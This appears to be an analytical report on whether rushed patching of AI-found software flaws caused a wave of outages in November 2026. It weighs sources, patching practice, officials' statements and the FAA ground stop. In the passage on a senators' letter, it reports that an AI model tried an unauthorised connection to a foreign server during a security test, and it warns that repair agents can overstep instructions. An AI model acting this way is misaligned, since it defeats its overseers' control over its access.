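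Stanciuc handled the story best. She named Stein, gave the number of sources, and wrote that The Next Web had "not independently verified the report". The headline on the page includes the word "reportedly", but many people see only a shorter version that the site supplies for search engines and social media, which omits it.

CyberScoop, which covers cybersecurity policy, is a harder case because its article was careful but still gave a stronger impression than the evidence supports. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, called the conversations "Hill briefings" and the speakers "industry and government officials", a wider group than Wall Street executives and the NSA. "Briefings" may have come from Stein's description of the congressional official as "briefed on the matter", but that phrase means only that someone,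 perhaps a colleague, had briefed the official.

Starks reported that lawmakers from both intelligence committees and administration officials had connected the outages with patching. But the administration's witnesses did not say that AI had found the flaws. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House committee, spoke only of what might happen, saying that faster discovery and patching "could cause more frequent outages".

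Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, so their senior members are among the first people the agency would tell about a failure of its network. If the NSA explained the outage to Warner and he then spoke about it in public, his statement and Stein's story have the same source, though a reader could reasonably mistake them for independent accounts.

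### Whether anyone else confirmed or denied it

No other news outlet appears to have confirmed through its own sources that the conversations took place. The Next Web, the Daily Mail, Futurism, Fortune and CyberScoop all credited The Washington Sun, so their reports rely on the same three people.

Warner's office came closest to confirming the story. An unnamed spokesperson for his team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA's outage and to "the banking outages", which is a weaker claim than saying the patches caused them. Those are two of the three failures that Stein named. The statement leaves out the third, the flight halt, as one would expect if the information had come from banks and the NSA. But the spokesperson did not say who had told the senator's staff, or whether anyone from a bank had spoken to them.

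In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026), Senator Warner said that organisations were under pressure to patch flaws "often all at once", which strained "systems that weren't built to handle that pace of change". Stein's congressional official made a very similar argument in very similar words. Warner cannot have got the idea from reading Stein's story, because his statement went online at 5:35 p.m. in Washington on 17 November, about two hours before the story did.

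Several people in Congress may have heard the same account that day and repeated it in similar terms, which would support Stein. Or Stein's official may have worked for Warner or had just read his statement, in which case the statement would not be independent evidence. Both possibilities fit the evidence, and both make it likely that the account was already circulating in Congress before the Sun printed it. Warner called his assessment preliminary and did not name any affected systems or give technical findings, as Prokerala's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) noted.

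A week later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave a similar explanation under his own name. He blamed recent banking glitches on real-time AI cybersecurity patching and assured customers that their money was safe, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026), published on 24 November. This is the best evidence that senior bankers believed the explanation Stein attributed to them. It does not show that Moynihan or anyone else had given that explanation to Congress, and by then it had been in the news for a week. It is also unclear from Betz's wording whether AI had found the flaws or was doing the patching.

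Moynihan did have reason to know about this kind of work. In October, Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cited. With 4,000 people making changes to a bank's systems, it would be surprising if nothing ever broke. What Moynihan could not have known at first hand is what happened inside JPMorgan on 16 November, and Bank of America had said that day that its own banking services were working normally. (Forlini nevertheless listed Bank of America and Wells Fargo, along with JPMorgan, among the banks that had outages that week.)

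Other news outlets, including CBS News in *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, relied on their own sources to report that patching caused the NSA's outage. Their reports add support for that explanation but are not evidence of what anyone told Congress.

Outside support for the claim that patching caused the outages as a group is mostly opinion. Forlini reported that Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that "some of the recent outages" followed from a deluge of patches. His company works with many large organisations and may well have seen this happen, but it also sells products to people worried about it. The experts in BNN Bloomberg's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) thought patching was the likely cause. Reasoning from the number of patches and the timing of the failures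 can show that this explanation is plausible, but it can't establish what an executive told a senator.

Neither the NSA nor any bank appears to have publicly denied that the conversations took place. Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated the story's main claim "misleading" and pointed to the different explanations the organisations had given in public. But giving a different explanation in public is not the same as denying what was said in private. The lack of a denial is also weak evidence that the story is right, because intelligence agencies and banks often refuse to discuss what they tell Congress, whether or not the reporting is accurate.

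## How a rush of patches can take down a working system

Stein's congressional official spoke of more patches than "the system was designed for", and could have meant either the computers or the procedures for approving changes. The procedures fit the phrase better. Installing patches takes some processor time and often a restart, but a server usually runs about as fast with forty new patches as it did without them. Patches can overload computers indirectly, however, when thousands of machines restart together.

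Banks built those procedures for a slower flow of work. The consultancy Deloitte notes that their approval chains and scheduled patch windows put control ahead of speed and were not built for continuous repair on a large scale. At a June panel discussion, *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026), Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable said one software company had told him that two years earlier it had about 50 flaws that needed urgent patches. With Mythos it was finding 40 a day, which Schwartz put at a 300-fold increase. The company's customers then have to install its patches, though usually in bundles.

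### A careful installation, and what gets cut

The US standards agency NIST publishes advice on this work. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, allow for a lot of variation, but a careful installation on an important system goes roughly like this:

1. Staff confirm that the patch is genuine and try it on a test copy of the system, where a failure does no harm.
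2. They install it on a small first group of real machines, which engineers call canaries. A large rollout may have two such rounds, a few days with technical staff and then a few weeks with volunteers from across the organisation.
3. They wait for a maintenance window, a period when everyone has agreed that the system may be unavailable, such as early on a Sunday morning.
4. They install the patch on the remaining machines and restart them if necessary, because many patches take effect only after a restart.
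5. They check that the patch is in place and that the programs relying on the machine still work.
6. If something has broken, they roll back, which means removing the patch, returning to the previous version or restoring the machine from a backup.

For emergencies, Souppaya and Scarfone recommend the same approach, but much faster. The canary stage lasts between a few minutes and a few hours, and the other machines get the patch in the following hours or days. Weeks of observation can therefore shrink to an afternoon, which is too short to reveal a fault that appears only under Monday-morning traffic or during month-end accounting.

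Many organisations cut the testing further than that. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". He said these patches change the parts that everything else depends on, such as the kernel, the core of an operating system. Cliff Steinhauer told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully. Both were speaking generally and did not claim to know what had happened at a particular bank or agency.

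Installing many patches at once also makes it harder to undo a bad one. If a system fails the morning after staff install a single patch, they know what to remove first. After installing forty, they have to find the bad one or remove them all, which brings back the security flaws they fixed.

Large batches can build up even when only one flaw is urgent. New patches often depend on earlier ones, as Souppaya and Scarfone point out, so an organisation that has put off routine patching must install the backlog before the emergency fix. An agency with old, neglected systems could easily have to install months of patches in one night.

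### Four ways to fail

Sometimes the patch itself is faulty. Microsoft's September 2026 release contained 974 security updates and made some Windows machines unstable, according to *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos* (Harper, 2026). *Microsoft Rushes Emergency Windows 11 Patches After Record Patch Tuesday* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports problems with Remote Desktop, which lets people use a computer from elsewhere; Hyper-V, which runs several virtual computers on one machine; Linux virtual machines; and USB audio. Microsoft had to issue an emergency update.

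It issued another in November, because that month's patch for Windows Server 2025 could crash servers. KBY Technologies' *Windows Server 2025 Hotpatch KB5138318 Fixes IPv6 Crash* (2026) explains that the crash could happen when certain stored network routes expired. A server could therefore pass every check straight after installation and crash later.

A rushed patch may also be incomplete. PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, released two emergency patches on 28 August 2026 while attackers were already exploiting flaws in its software. A third followed within days, and a commentator for the security training company SANS said that even that one wasn't final. Another SANS commentator defended PaperCut, arguing that a second patch can be a sign that the response is still working. That seems fair for a company under attack, but each new version still meant another disruptive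 installation for customers.

The best-known faulty update came from the security company CrowdStrike on 19 July 2024, and it changed the company's Falcon software, which watches computers for signs of attack. The update made Falcon look for a 21st item in a list of only 20, which crashed Windows on 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they started and could not receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Although the update contained new data for detecting threats and did not repair a vulnerability, it is a good example of what canaries are for, because CrowdStrike had sent it to customers everywhere without trying it on a small group first.

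A sound patch can also expose a latent defect that was there before. The restart is often what does it. Suppose an engineer changed a setting on a server three years ago and forgot to save it permanently. The server works until someone restarts it, and then it comes back with the old setting and cannot find its database. Jay Clayton's remark that some systems did "not come back up" after the PHP patching, which Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported, would fit a failure of this kind, although it would fit a faulty patch just as well. (Microsoft's email outage was a little different, because the July change itself contained the defect.)

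A patch can also stop two systems from working together even though each still works alone. For example, one may drop an old encryption method that the other still needs. A change to just one of them can be enough. Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Updates Can Cause Boot Loops With Old PxHlpa64.sys Driver* (2026) reports that some Windows 11 computers may fail to start after recent updates if they have an old version of that driver and a particular Windows security feature is switched on. Owners can avoid this by updating or removing the old software before installing the Windows updates, but only if they know it is there.

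Liz Chernow of the internet provider Comcast told the June panel that her company has to check that a patch to one part of its network does not break another. This checking quickly gets harder as batches of patches grow, because ten changed programs form 45 pairs that might conflict, and forty form 780. Somebody has to know which pairs interact, even though most never do.

In the last kind of failure, many machines restart at once and all send requests to the same shared service, usually the one that checks passwords. This can happen without a bad patch, hidden fault or mismatch. Suppose 30,000 machines restart together and the login service can handle 50 requests a second. The last machine waits ten minutes. If each machine tries again after 30 seconds without a reply, the repeated requests join the queue and it may never clear. Spreading the restarts over a night avoids the problem, but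 a team on a deadline may have only a few hours. This is the only case in which patches "overwhelm" a system in the ordinary sense. The NSA staggered arrival times to prevent a similar crush of people.

### The odds, with invented numbers

Even if each patch is very safe, a large number of them may not be. As an illustration, suppose that every patch has a 0.2% chance of causing an outage and that the patches fail independently of one another. The chance that a single patch causes no trouble is then 0.998. The chance that *n* patches all cause no trouble is 0.998 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one outage is

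1 − (1 − 0.002)^*n*

This comes to 29% for 170 patches, about the number of flaws Microsoft fixed in October 2025, and 94% for 1,400, about the number it fixed in October 2026.

The 94% is not a reliable estimate for a real bank. No organisation runs all of Microsoft's software, and the fixes arrive in bundles, so there are far fewer than 1,400 separate installations. Some machines also never get patched. One of the SANS commentators recalled that this happened to 10–20% of affected systems after past emergencies. The formula also counts all outages equally, though most would be small, such as an hour without the staff canteen's payment system.

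Patches also don't fail independently. When one mistake spoils several fixes in a bundle, they tend to cause trouble on the same day, which makes a trouble-free month more likely than the formula suggests but a bad day worse. Conflicts between patches make a trouble-free month less likely, because two fixes that are harmless separately can do damage together.

If testing catches three out of every four bad patches, the chance that any one patch causes an outage falls to 0.05%, and the chance of at least one outage from 1,400 patches falls from 94% to about 50%. On these invented figures, an organisation that goes from 170 tested patches to 1,400 untested ones raises its chance of at least one outage from 8% to 94%. The private account is plausible as a general explanation because a rush raises both the number of patches and the risk of each one.

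The 0.2% failure rate is the weak point of this estimate. Souppaya and Scarfone give no rate, saying only that some fixes may cause operational problems but most will not. They suggest that buyers ask each supplier how often customers have significant trouble with its patches, which suggests that suppliers don't routinely publish this. The September release allows a very crude check. If the four problems that Abdullahi listed came from four different fixes, about 0.4% of the 974 fixes broke something. But broken USB audio is not an outage, and most organisations that installed the release presumably kept working. The true rate of outages that customers would notice is probably well below 0.2% per patch.

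### Outage now or break-in later

Souppaya and Scarfone say that installing a patch sooner gives attackers less time, but also leaves less time for testing and so makes a disruption more likely. Testing first reduces that risk but gives attackers more time, takes staff time and can still miss problems. They favour patching, arguing that an organisation can largely control the disruption from its own patches but cannot control an attack.

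Patching is the safer choice when the installation is planned and a rollback is ready. That argument is less convincing for forty patches at midnight, when the organisation has given up much of the control that was supposed to make patching safer. After the November outages, former security officials similarly warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime if staff are not careful (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

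Waiting to install a patch has also become more dangerous. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that at least one group of attackers now has AI software that works backwards from a new patch to the flaw and then carries out an attack, with no human involved. Google Threat Intelligence Group published this finding on 16 November, and Markovic covered it in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). It came too late to explain the previous week's rush to patch, but Kate Charlet of Google had told the June panel that attackers were already using AI to help build attacks.

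The evidence for the fully automatic version is limited, since it came from one server that the attackers had left exposed. Google's analysts also found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes them easier to catch, and that defenders face many AI-written attacks that don't work. Still, the tools are likely to improve, and relying on attackers to be slow is a poor defence.

Fast patching also can't protect systems from flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Google counted 22 such flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025.

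With the invented rates from earlier, skipping the tests on the patch for one flaw raises the chance of an outage from 0.05% to 0.2%, an increase of 0.15 percentage points. Suppose the tests take a week and a break-in would do ten times as much damage as an outage. Testing is then worth the wait only if the chance of a break-in through that flaw during that week is below 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700. The chance is surely far higher for a server that faces the internet when an attack is already circulating, and probably far lower for a flaw that an attacker could use only from inside a locked building. CISA's directive sorts flaws in much the same way, and this reasoning supports it, because a single deadline would be too slow for some flaws and needlessly risky for others.

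Organisations can also reduce the danger while they test. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend preparing temporary measures, such as switching off the vulnerable feature or cutting the machine off from others. PaperCut told customers to immediately block access from untrusted internet addresses. This can give organisations a few more days to test, but it doesn't work for a service the public has to reach, such as a bank's website.

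The people who write patches are also coming under pressure to work faster. *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that new disclosure policies will soon give software makers and open-source maintainers 30 days to fix a reported flaw. The deadline should shorten the time that flaws stay open, but if makers meet it by testing less, more faults in the patches will reach customers, who now have less time to catch them.

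## What officials and lawmakers said on the record

On 17 November, while the NSA was still trying to restore its network, several senior officials explained the outages under their own names. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the most. His office oversees US intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he was better placed than most to hear what had gone wrong there.

According to Tucker and Toropin, Clayton told CNBC that many organisations were patching legacy systems they knew to be outdated and vulnerable, and that taking systems down and restarting them sometimes causes this sort of trouble. He said it was time for "an upgrade across our digital infrastructure", which covers much more than security patches. For example, it would include a bank replacing a thirty-year-old payments program for reasons unrelated to AI-found flaws.

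He was more specific on Fox News, apparently the same day. He said some systems did "not come back up" after the patching that followed October's PHP alert, and added, "That is what has happened at the NSA today." Grantham-Philips and colleagues quoted both remarks.

Clayton gave the most useful official statement about the NSA's outage, because he named the agency, the software and the point at which the work failed. Stein's sources had not named any flaws. AI had helped to show that the PHP flaws were dangerous, so Clayton's explanation comes close to the private account even though he did not mention AI. But he did not say that anyone had rushed the work by skipping tests or installing too many patches at once, and a failure to restart is a different problem from overload. He was also probably passing on the NSA's early diagnosis.

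Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had spoken to CNBC about new technology on top of very old computer systems. He and Clayton agreed that old equipment was the weak point, but Clayton thought patches had disturbed it, while Mullin spoke of new technology in general. Mullin may have been generalising from the ground stop, which he had spent the previous days dealing with and which the administration blamed on newly installed routers.

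Marco Rubio, President Trump's Secretary of State and national security adviser, was travelling with the president in Asia. He told reporters that the events were separate and "different in their causation", and that some of the causes were highly technical. He conceded it was unsettling to read about a new failure every day, but said the government had "zero evidence" that hackers, criminals or another country were responsible.

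If Rubio was right that the outages had different causes, the private account cannot explain all of them, though it could still be right about one or two. His remark is hard to test because he did not name any of the causes.

### Which statements came before the Sun's story

The Washington Sun published Stein's story at 7:45 p.m. Washington time on 17 November. Anyone who spoke before then could not have taken the explanation from the newspaper, but they could have heard it from the same people who told Stein's sources.

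| Speaker | When | Explanation | Before the story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullin, on CNBC | Early enough for Stein to quote him | New technology on old systems | Yes |
| Senator Warner, written statement | 17 November, 5:35 p.m. | Pressure to patch AI-found flaws all at once | Yes |
| Clayton, on CNBC | 17 November, by 8:42 p.m. | Patching and upgrading of legacy systems | Probably |
| Rubio, to reporters | By 8:42 p.m. the same day | Several different causes | Probably |
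| Clayton, on Fox News | Apparently 17 November | PHP patching, at the NSA | Unclear |
| Clayton, Mullin and Raia, at a House hearing | 18 November | Maintenance, technical changes, patching | No |
| Representative Walkinshaw, at the same hearing | 18 November | Frantic patching as attacks increase | No |
| Representative Himes, statement | 18 November | Faster patching could cause more outages | No |

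Tucker and Toropin's article, which quotes Clayton's CNBC interview and Rubio, is stamped 8:42 p.m., 57 minutes after the Sun's story. Reporters could have gathered and published both men's remarks in that time, but the two more likely spoke before the Sun's story appeared.

Warner's time is more certain because he also posted his explanation on X, in a post that Stanciuc linked to. The post's identification number encodes the time he posted it, 5:38 p.m., which was three minutes after the statement appeared on his website.

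Warner is the only person on the list known to have blamed the patching of AI-found flaws before the story came out. Everyone else who certainly or probably spoke before 7:45 p.m. left AI out of their explanation, at least in the remarks that reporters quoted.

### Whether Warner and Himes confirm the private account

Warner said the outages appeared to result from how quickly AI was changing cybersecurity, Starks reported. Warner thought the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems" rather than malicious activity, but added that "we still need to get to the bottom of these incidents".

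Warner may have heard the same account as Stein's sources through his work on the Senate intelligence or banking committee. If so, his statement would show that people were giving Congress this explanation, but not that it was correct.

Warner may also have needed no private briefing. Tucker and Toropin wrote that he "echoed" Clayton, who had blamed patching on national television. Anyone who had followed the PHP emergency and Microsoft's record patch releases could have added the part about AI. Warner's statement is general enough to fit this possibility, since it refers to "companies and government agencies" without naming one. His statement would independently confirm the private account only if he had seen something that Stein's sources had not, such as an engineer's report, and he did not claim that he had.

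Himes's remarks are even weaker evidence. He spoke on Wednesday, when the Sun's story was already public, and his warning about more frequent outages was a prediction rather than a finding about November.

Himes mainly defended the patching. He called its "breakneck pace" vital to the security of all IT infrastructure, and said that disruptions are a fact of life and that organisations could prepare for them much better. He seems to have worried that people would conclude from the outages that organisations should patch less. That worry is reasonable, and his point holds whether or not patches caused any particular failure.

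The private account of the NSA's outage, Clayton's remarks and perhaps Warner's statement may all be based on information from the agency. Relying on a single source matters less here than in most stories, because only the NSA could know what happened to its network. But if its first diagnosis was wrong, any account that relied on it repeated the mistake.

None of the officials who spoke that week regulates banks, and neither Clayton nor Mullin nor Rubio gave a cause for JPMorgan's outage in particular. The idea that patching caused it still rests mainly on Stein's three sources, Warner's staff and, a week later, the head of a rival bank.

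### The hearing of 18 November

In 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee held its annual hearing on threats to the country the morning after the Sun's story. Clayton and Mullin testified with Christopher Raia, the deputy director of the FBI. Nobody appeared for the FAA, the NSA or a bank, so the committee could not question anyone who ran a system that had failed.

Lawmakers also used the session to question Mullin on subjects other than the outages. Democrats had just won control of both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and this was a chance to confront a member of the cabinet. According to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*, lawmakers pressed him on deadly encounters between immigration officers and the public, and asked why he had flown to a college football game in Louisiana on the Saturday after the ground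 stop, while travellers were still stuck at airports.

In his opening remarks, Clayton said the public was right to ask about the timing of the outages, but that "based on what we know today" they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Gooding (2026), in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*, also quoted him as saying officials had reached this view after "a great deal of digital diligence".

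That was much vaguer than what he had told Fox News. "Maintenance and technical changes" covers a patch at the NSA, new routers at the FAA, an internal update at Apple and a July change at Microsoft. It also covers most other outages at large organisations, except those caused by attacks, fires and power cuts. The description is probably accurate, but it doesn't explain why so many failures happened in one week.

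Later in the hearing, Clayton said organisations were patching and upgrading their systems at an increasing rate as a result of "advancements in compute, and in applications". Starks noted that the witnesses repeatedly blamed patching without specifying that AI had found the flaws. *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) likewise reported that the witnesses attributed the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching.

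"Compute" is the AI industry's usual word for processing power, so Clayton may have been referring indirectly to AI. He knew about the connection, because he also chairs the White House's task force on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. He may have preferred not to blame a technology that the administration promotes, or he may have been speaking loosely. Either way, his silence about AI is poor evidence against the private account.

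All three witnesses said there was no evidence that an attack had caused the outages. Mullin put his confidence at 98%. That figure was probably a rough estimate, but he was sensible to leave some room for doubt, because the NSA had not finished restoring its network and JPMorgan had published almost nothing about its failure.

The witnesses also reported no sign that adversaries were exploiting the time organisations need to install patches. Two days earlier, Google had reported that at least one group of attackers had software that could use a new patch to find the flaw it fixed. If the witnesses meant that nobody had exploited this delay at the organisations in the news, they and Google could both be right. The claim would be too optimistic as a general description of the autumn.

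Mullin talked more about the ground stop. He said that the whole government had gone to work on it and that controllers had landed more than 4,000 planes without incident. According to KSL, the administration said the new routers had flooded the FAA's telecommunications system with data. That explanation fits "technical changes" much better than "patching." The head of the FAA testified about the failure in December.

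### Were the outages "unrelated"?

Clayton called the incidents "unrelated", but James Walkinshaw, a Democrat from Virginia, objected: "The recent tech outages are not coincidences, and they are connected to cybersecurity." He said attacks were "exploding" and everyone was "frantically patching systems" in response.

Officials and lawmakers disagreed less than it sounded. Suppose nine cars crash on an icy morning. One driver had worn tyres, another was looking at a phone, and no crash caused another. An insurer would treat them as nine separate accidents. But the ice explains why there were nine that morning and none the day before, and the council should still have salted the roads.

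Walkinshaw argued that the same pressure was behind all the outages. JPMorgan's outage did not cause the NSA's, and he did not suggest that it had. Clayton had said that the rate of patching was increasing, and had told CNBC that outages happen when people patch. Together, these statements amount to a milder version of Walkinshaw's argument.

Walkinshaw still needed to show that organisations had been under this pressure and that it had led to the particular failures. The first is easy to support, but Starks quotes no evidence from him about any single outage. Walkinshaw's explanation also differed slightly from the private account, because he attributed the frantic patching to a rise in attacks and, in the words Starks quotes, did not mention AI. Starks nevertheless presents lawmakers as having been more explicit about AI than the witnesses.

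The choice of word affects what Congress might do. If the outages were unrelated, each organisation can repair its own equipment and the government has little to add. A common cause would make it reasonable for lawmakers to ask whether the government has been making the problem better or worse, and Walkinshaw then turned immediately to CISA.

### The dispute over CISA's staff

The administration has cut CISA's budget and workforce sharply, and Walkinshaw contrasted the cuts with the rise in attacks. Mullin, whose department includes CISA, answered that the agency could still do its job thanks to "new technology that has come in". He did not say what the technology was. Members of both parties urged him to hire more people, and he said he had no news about the pace of hiring.

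CISA had also lacked a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office in early 2025. His original choice withdrew in 2026 after waiting months for the Senate to act. The news site Nextgov, which published DiMolfetta's report on the hearing, also reported that Trump had nominated Michael LoSapio, head of security at the software company Palantir.

Before the outages, Walkinshaw and Don Bacon, a Republican from Nebraska, had already called for Congress to restore and expand CISA's abilities, MeriTalk reported. Bacon said that the administration had weakened the agency because it did not appreciate how much CISA contributed to cyber defence. Two weeks before the hearing, Starks (2026) reported in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* that the cuts would be a target for Democratic oversight once the party took over the committees.

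A larger CISA probably would not have prevented many of the November failures. The agency does not maintain the NSA's or JPMorgan's computers, and it cannot give either organisation orders. More staff could have helped indirectly, by telling organisations sooner and more clearly which flaws were urgent and which could wait. CISA's June directive did this for civilian agencies, and a bank that followed the same approach would have fewer patches to rush. That is a decent argument for hiring more people, whatever caused the outages.

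### The letter from Senators Cantwell and Rounds

On the day of the Sun's story, Senators Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) and Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota) wrote to Clayton, the task force's chair, asking for a national effort against cyber threats that AI makes possible. Politico reported that they made the appeal on Tuesday night, according to Political Wire's *Senators Urge ‘Immediate’ Action On AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

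Several news outlets covered the letter alongside the outages, and it is easy to assume that the senators were responding to them. But the full text, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, does not mention the failures at Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan, Apple or the NSA. The senators gave four other reasons for urgency:

- AI had uncovered the PHP flaws, and governments and companies had shut down websites to patch them.
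- Banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts and could not always tell whether the customer had sent them.
- Cyberattacks in Japan had led to large leaks of data.
- In a security test, a Chinese AI model called Qwen had tried to make an unauthorised connection to a server in China.

The omission is a little surprising because Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the FAA, and Rounds chairs a subcommittee on military cybersecurity. The NSA is part of the Defense Department. One possible reason is that their staff had drafted most of the letter before the outages.

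Fox Business linked the senators' appeal to the outages anyway. The summary of *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats* (Cirrone, 2026) begins by placing the appeal after "nationwide tech, bank and flight outages". A version for social media adds that the senators cited "banking disruptions". A reader would naturally think of the Chase outage, but the senators were writing about AI agents in people's accounts. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) more accurately describes the letter as a response to recent security incidents involving AI.

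One sentence in the letter bears on the outages. The senators warned that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months, "potentially disrupting essential services". They were describing a general danger and did not say that such a disruption had just occurred.

Their proposals would partly address that danger. They wanted the task force to bring together AI companies, security firms, operators of critical infrastructure and federal agencies. NIST would write standards for AI tools that find flaws, develop fixes and test them, and CISA would help spread these tools to hospitals, utilities and small businesses as well as large companies. The senators also wanted ways to protect exposed systems immediately, before a permanent fix is ready. This could prevent more outages than faster patching would, because an organisation that has temporarily blocked an attack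 has time to test the patch properly.

Cantwell and Rounds also proposed a "grand challenge", based partly on Operation Patchlight, a plan from the think tank Institute for Progress. Participants would use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software and show that they could shorten the time between discovering a serious flaw and having effective protection against it. NIST would measure the speed and reliability of the fixes. Measuring only speed would reward the kind of hurry that the private account blames for the outages.

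In the letter, the senators were more cautious about the AI tools themselves. They pointed out that an agent that can repair software can also insert dangerous code or go beyond its instructions, and they asked NIST for limits on what such agents can access and for continuous monitoring.

### The proposed review board

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, by DiMolfetta (2026), appeared on the day of the hearing. The bill it describes is probably the new House bill that Stanciuc mentioned in her article on the Sun's story. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies.

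The Sun's story is very unlikely to have inspired the bill, since it came out only the evening before. Lawmakers may have been working on the bill even before the outages, which then gave them a convenient example.

A review board could be very useful after outages like these. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes what it finds, even if the airline would prefer otherwise. After the November outages, Microsoft published a long report on its failure but JPMorgan offered only a few sentences, so the public learned far less about what went wrong at the bank. A board could narrow that gap if it had the power to demand evidence and to examine failures that no attacker had caused.

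In September, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts proposed a federal board to investigate both cyberattacks carried out with AI and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The power to investigate oversight failures matters here because, if officials are right that nobody attacked these systems, a board limited to attacks would have had no reason to look at them.

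Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 lapse, so sponsors of that autumn's bills had less than seven weeks from the hearing to pass them.

Congress could find out what happened without passing a new law. A committee could write to JPMorgan and ask which machine failed, what triggered the bug and whether anyone had recently installed a patch. Cantwell and Rounds did not ask any bank or agency for such a report in their letter. The intelligence committees can ask the NSA the same questions in closed session, but the public may never see the answers.

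## How well the private account fits each outage

Congress got detailed answers about one of the outages, the ground stop. The officials in charge of air traffic control testified about it on 1 and 2 December 2026, and nothing they described was a security patch. For the other failures, the evidence ranges from a named official's explanation of the NSA's outage to no explanation from United Airlines.

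The private account makes three claims that are easier to test separately: staff were installing security patches, the patches fixed flaws found by AI, and the hurry or the number of patches broke the system. An outage can fit one claim and not the others. In this table, "supported" means that a named official has publicly made the claim, and "compatible" means only that no public evidence rules it out.

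| Outage | Stated cause | Kind of change | Evidence of an AI-found flaw | Private account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | Latent defect in a change to gateway servers that began in July | Other update, purpose not stated | None | Contradicted on the hurry, otherwise unconfirmed |
| FAA, 13 November | Bad installation, faulty fibre line, incompatible routers | New hardware | None | Contradicted |
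| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug in the bank's own hardware | Not stated | None | Compatible but unconfirmed |
| United Airlines, 16 November | None given | Not stated | None | Compatible but unconfirmed |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Update of an unstated kind | None | Compatible but unconfirmed |
| Marriott, 17 November | "Technical issue" | Not stated | None | Compatible but unconfirmed |
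| NSA, from 17 November | Trouble during routine maintenance; PHP patching, according to Jay Clayton | Security patch | Partial, because AI showed that known PHP flaws were dangerous | Supported on the patching, unconfirmed on the hurry |

United has given no cause for its outage, which is as compatible with a burst pipe in the server room as with a rushed patch. Marriott's explanation is hardly more informative. Apple's is slightly more useful because it establishes that a change preceded the outage, but an update to a music service could be almost anything. None of the three companies said more when Grantham-Philips and colleagues asked, so these outages shouldn't count for or against the private account.

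### How one device in Arkansas stopped the country's flights

The ground stop began with a Juniper device, made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), that translates between old and new methods of sending data on the FAA's telecommunications network. L3Harris, a defence and technology contractor, owns and maintains the network, which carries radar data and controllers' communications around the country. Parts of it still run on copper lines and time-division multiplexing, a decades-old method that gives every signal a fixed, repeating slot on the line. Newer networks cut data into packets that share a line, usually fibre-optic. The FAA needs translating devices while it moves from the old method to the new one.

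FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House committee on 1 December that technicians had first tried and failed to install the device on 21 October, at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. They came back on Friday 13 November, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). The device again had trouble configuring itself on the network, because the fibre line it was supposed to use was faulty. The technician did not know about the fault and "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said.

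The forced installation set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line. The FAA put it at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026), a report for the trade publication CRN. That is only 200 to 250 a second, which modern equipment should handle easily. But Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that the device had created a "loop of data", according to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). In a loop, equipment receives messages it has already passed on and sends them out again, so traffic can keep growing even without new messages.

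Much of the equipment the flood hit was also very old. According to *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026), Duffy told CNBC in November that the flood hit Cisco machines from 2001 and that the new routers stayed up.

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, instability spread across 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude, and flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilking*, 2026). Radar and communications signals came and went, at times on the backup lines as well as the main ones, presumably because the backups ran through the same flooded network. The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers (CNA, *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop*, 2026).

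### Whose fault it was

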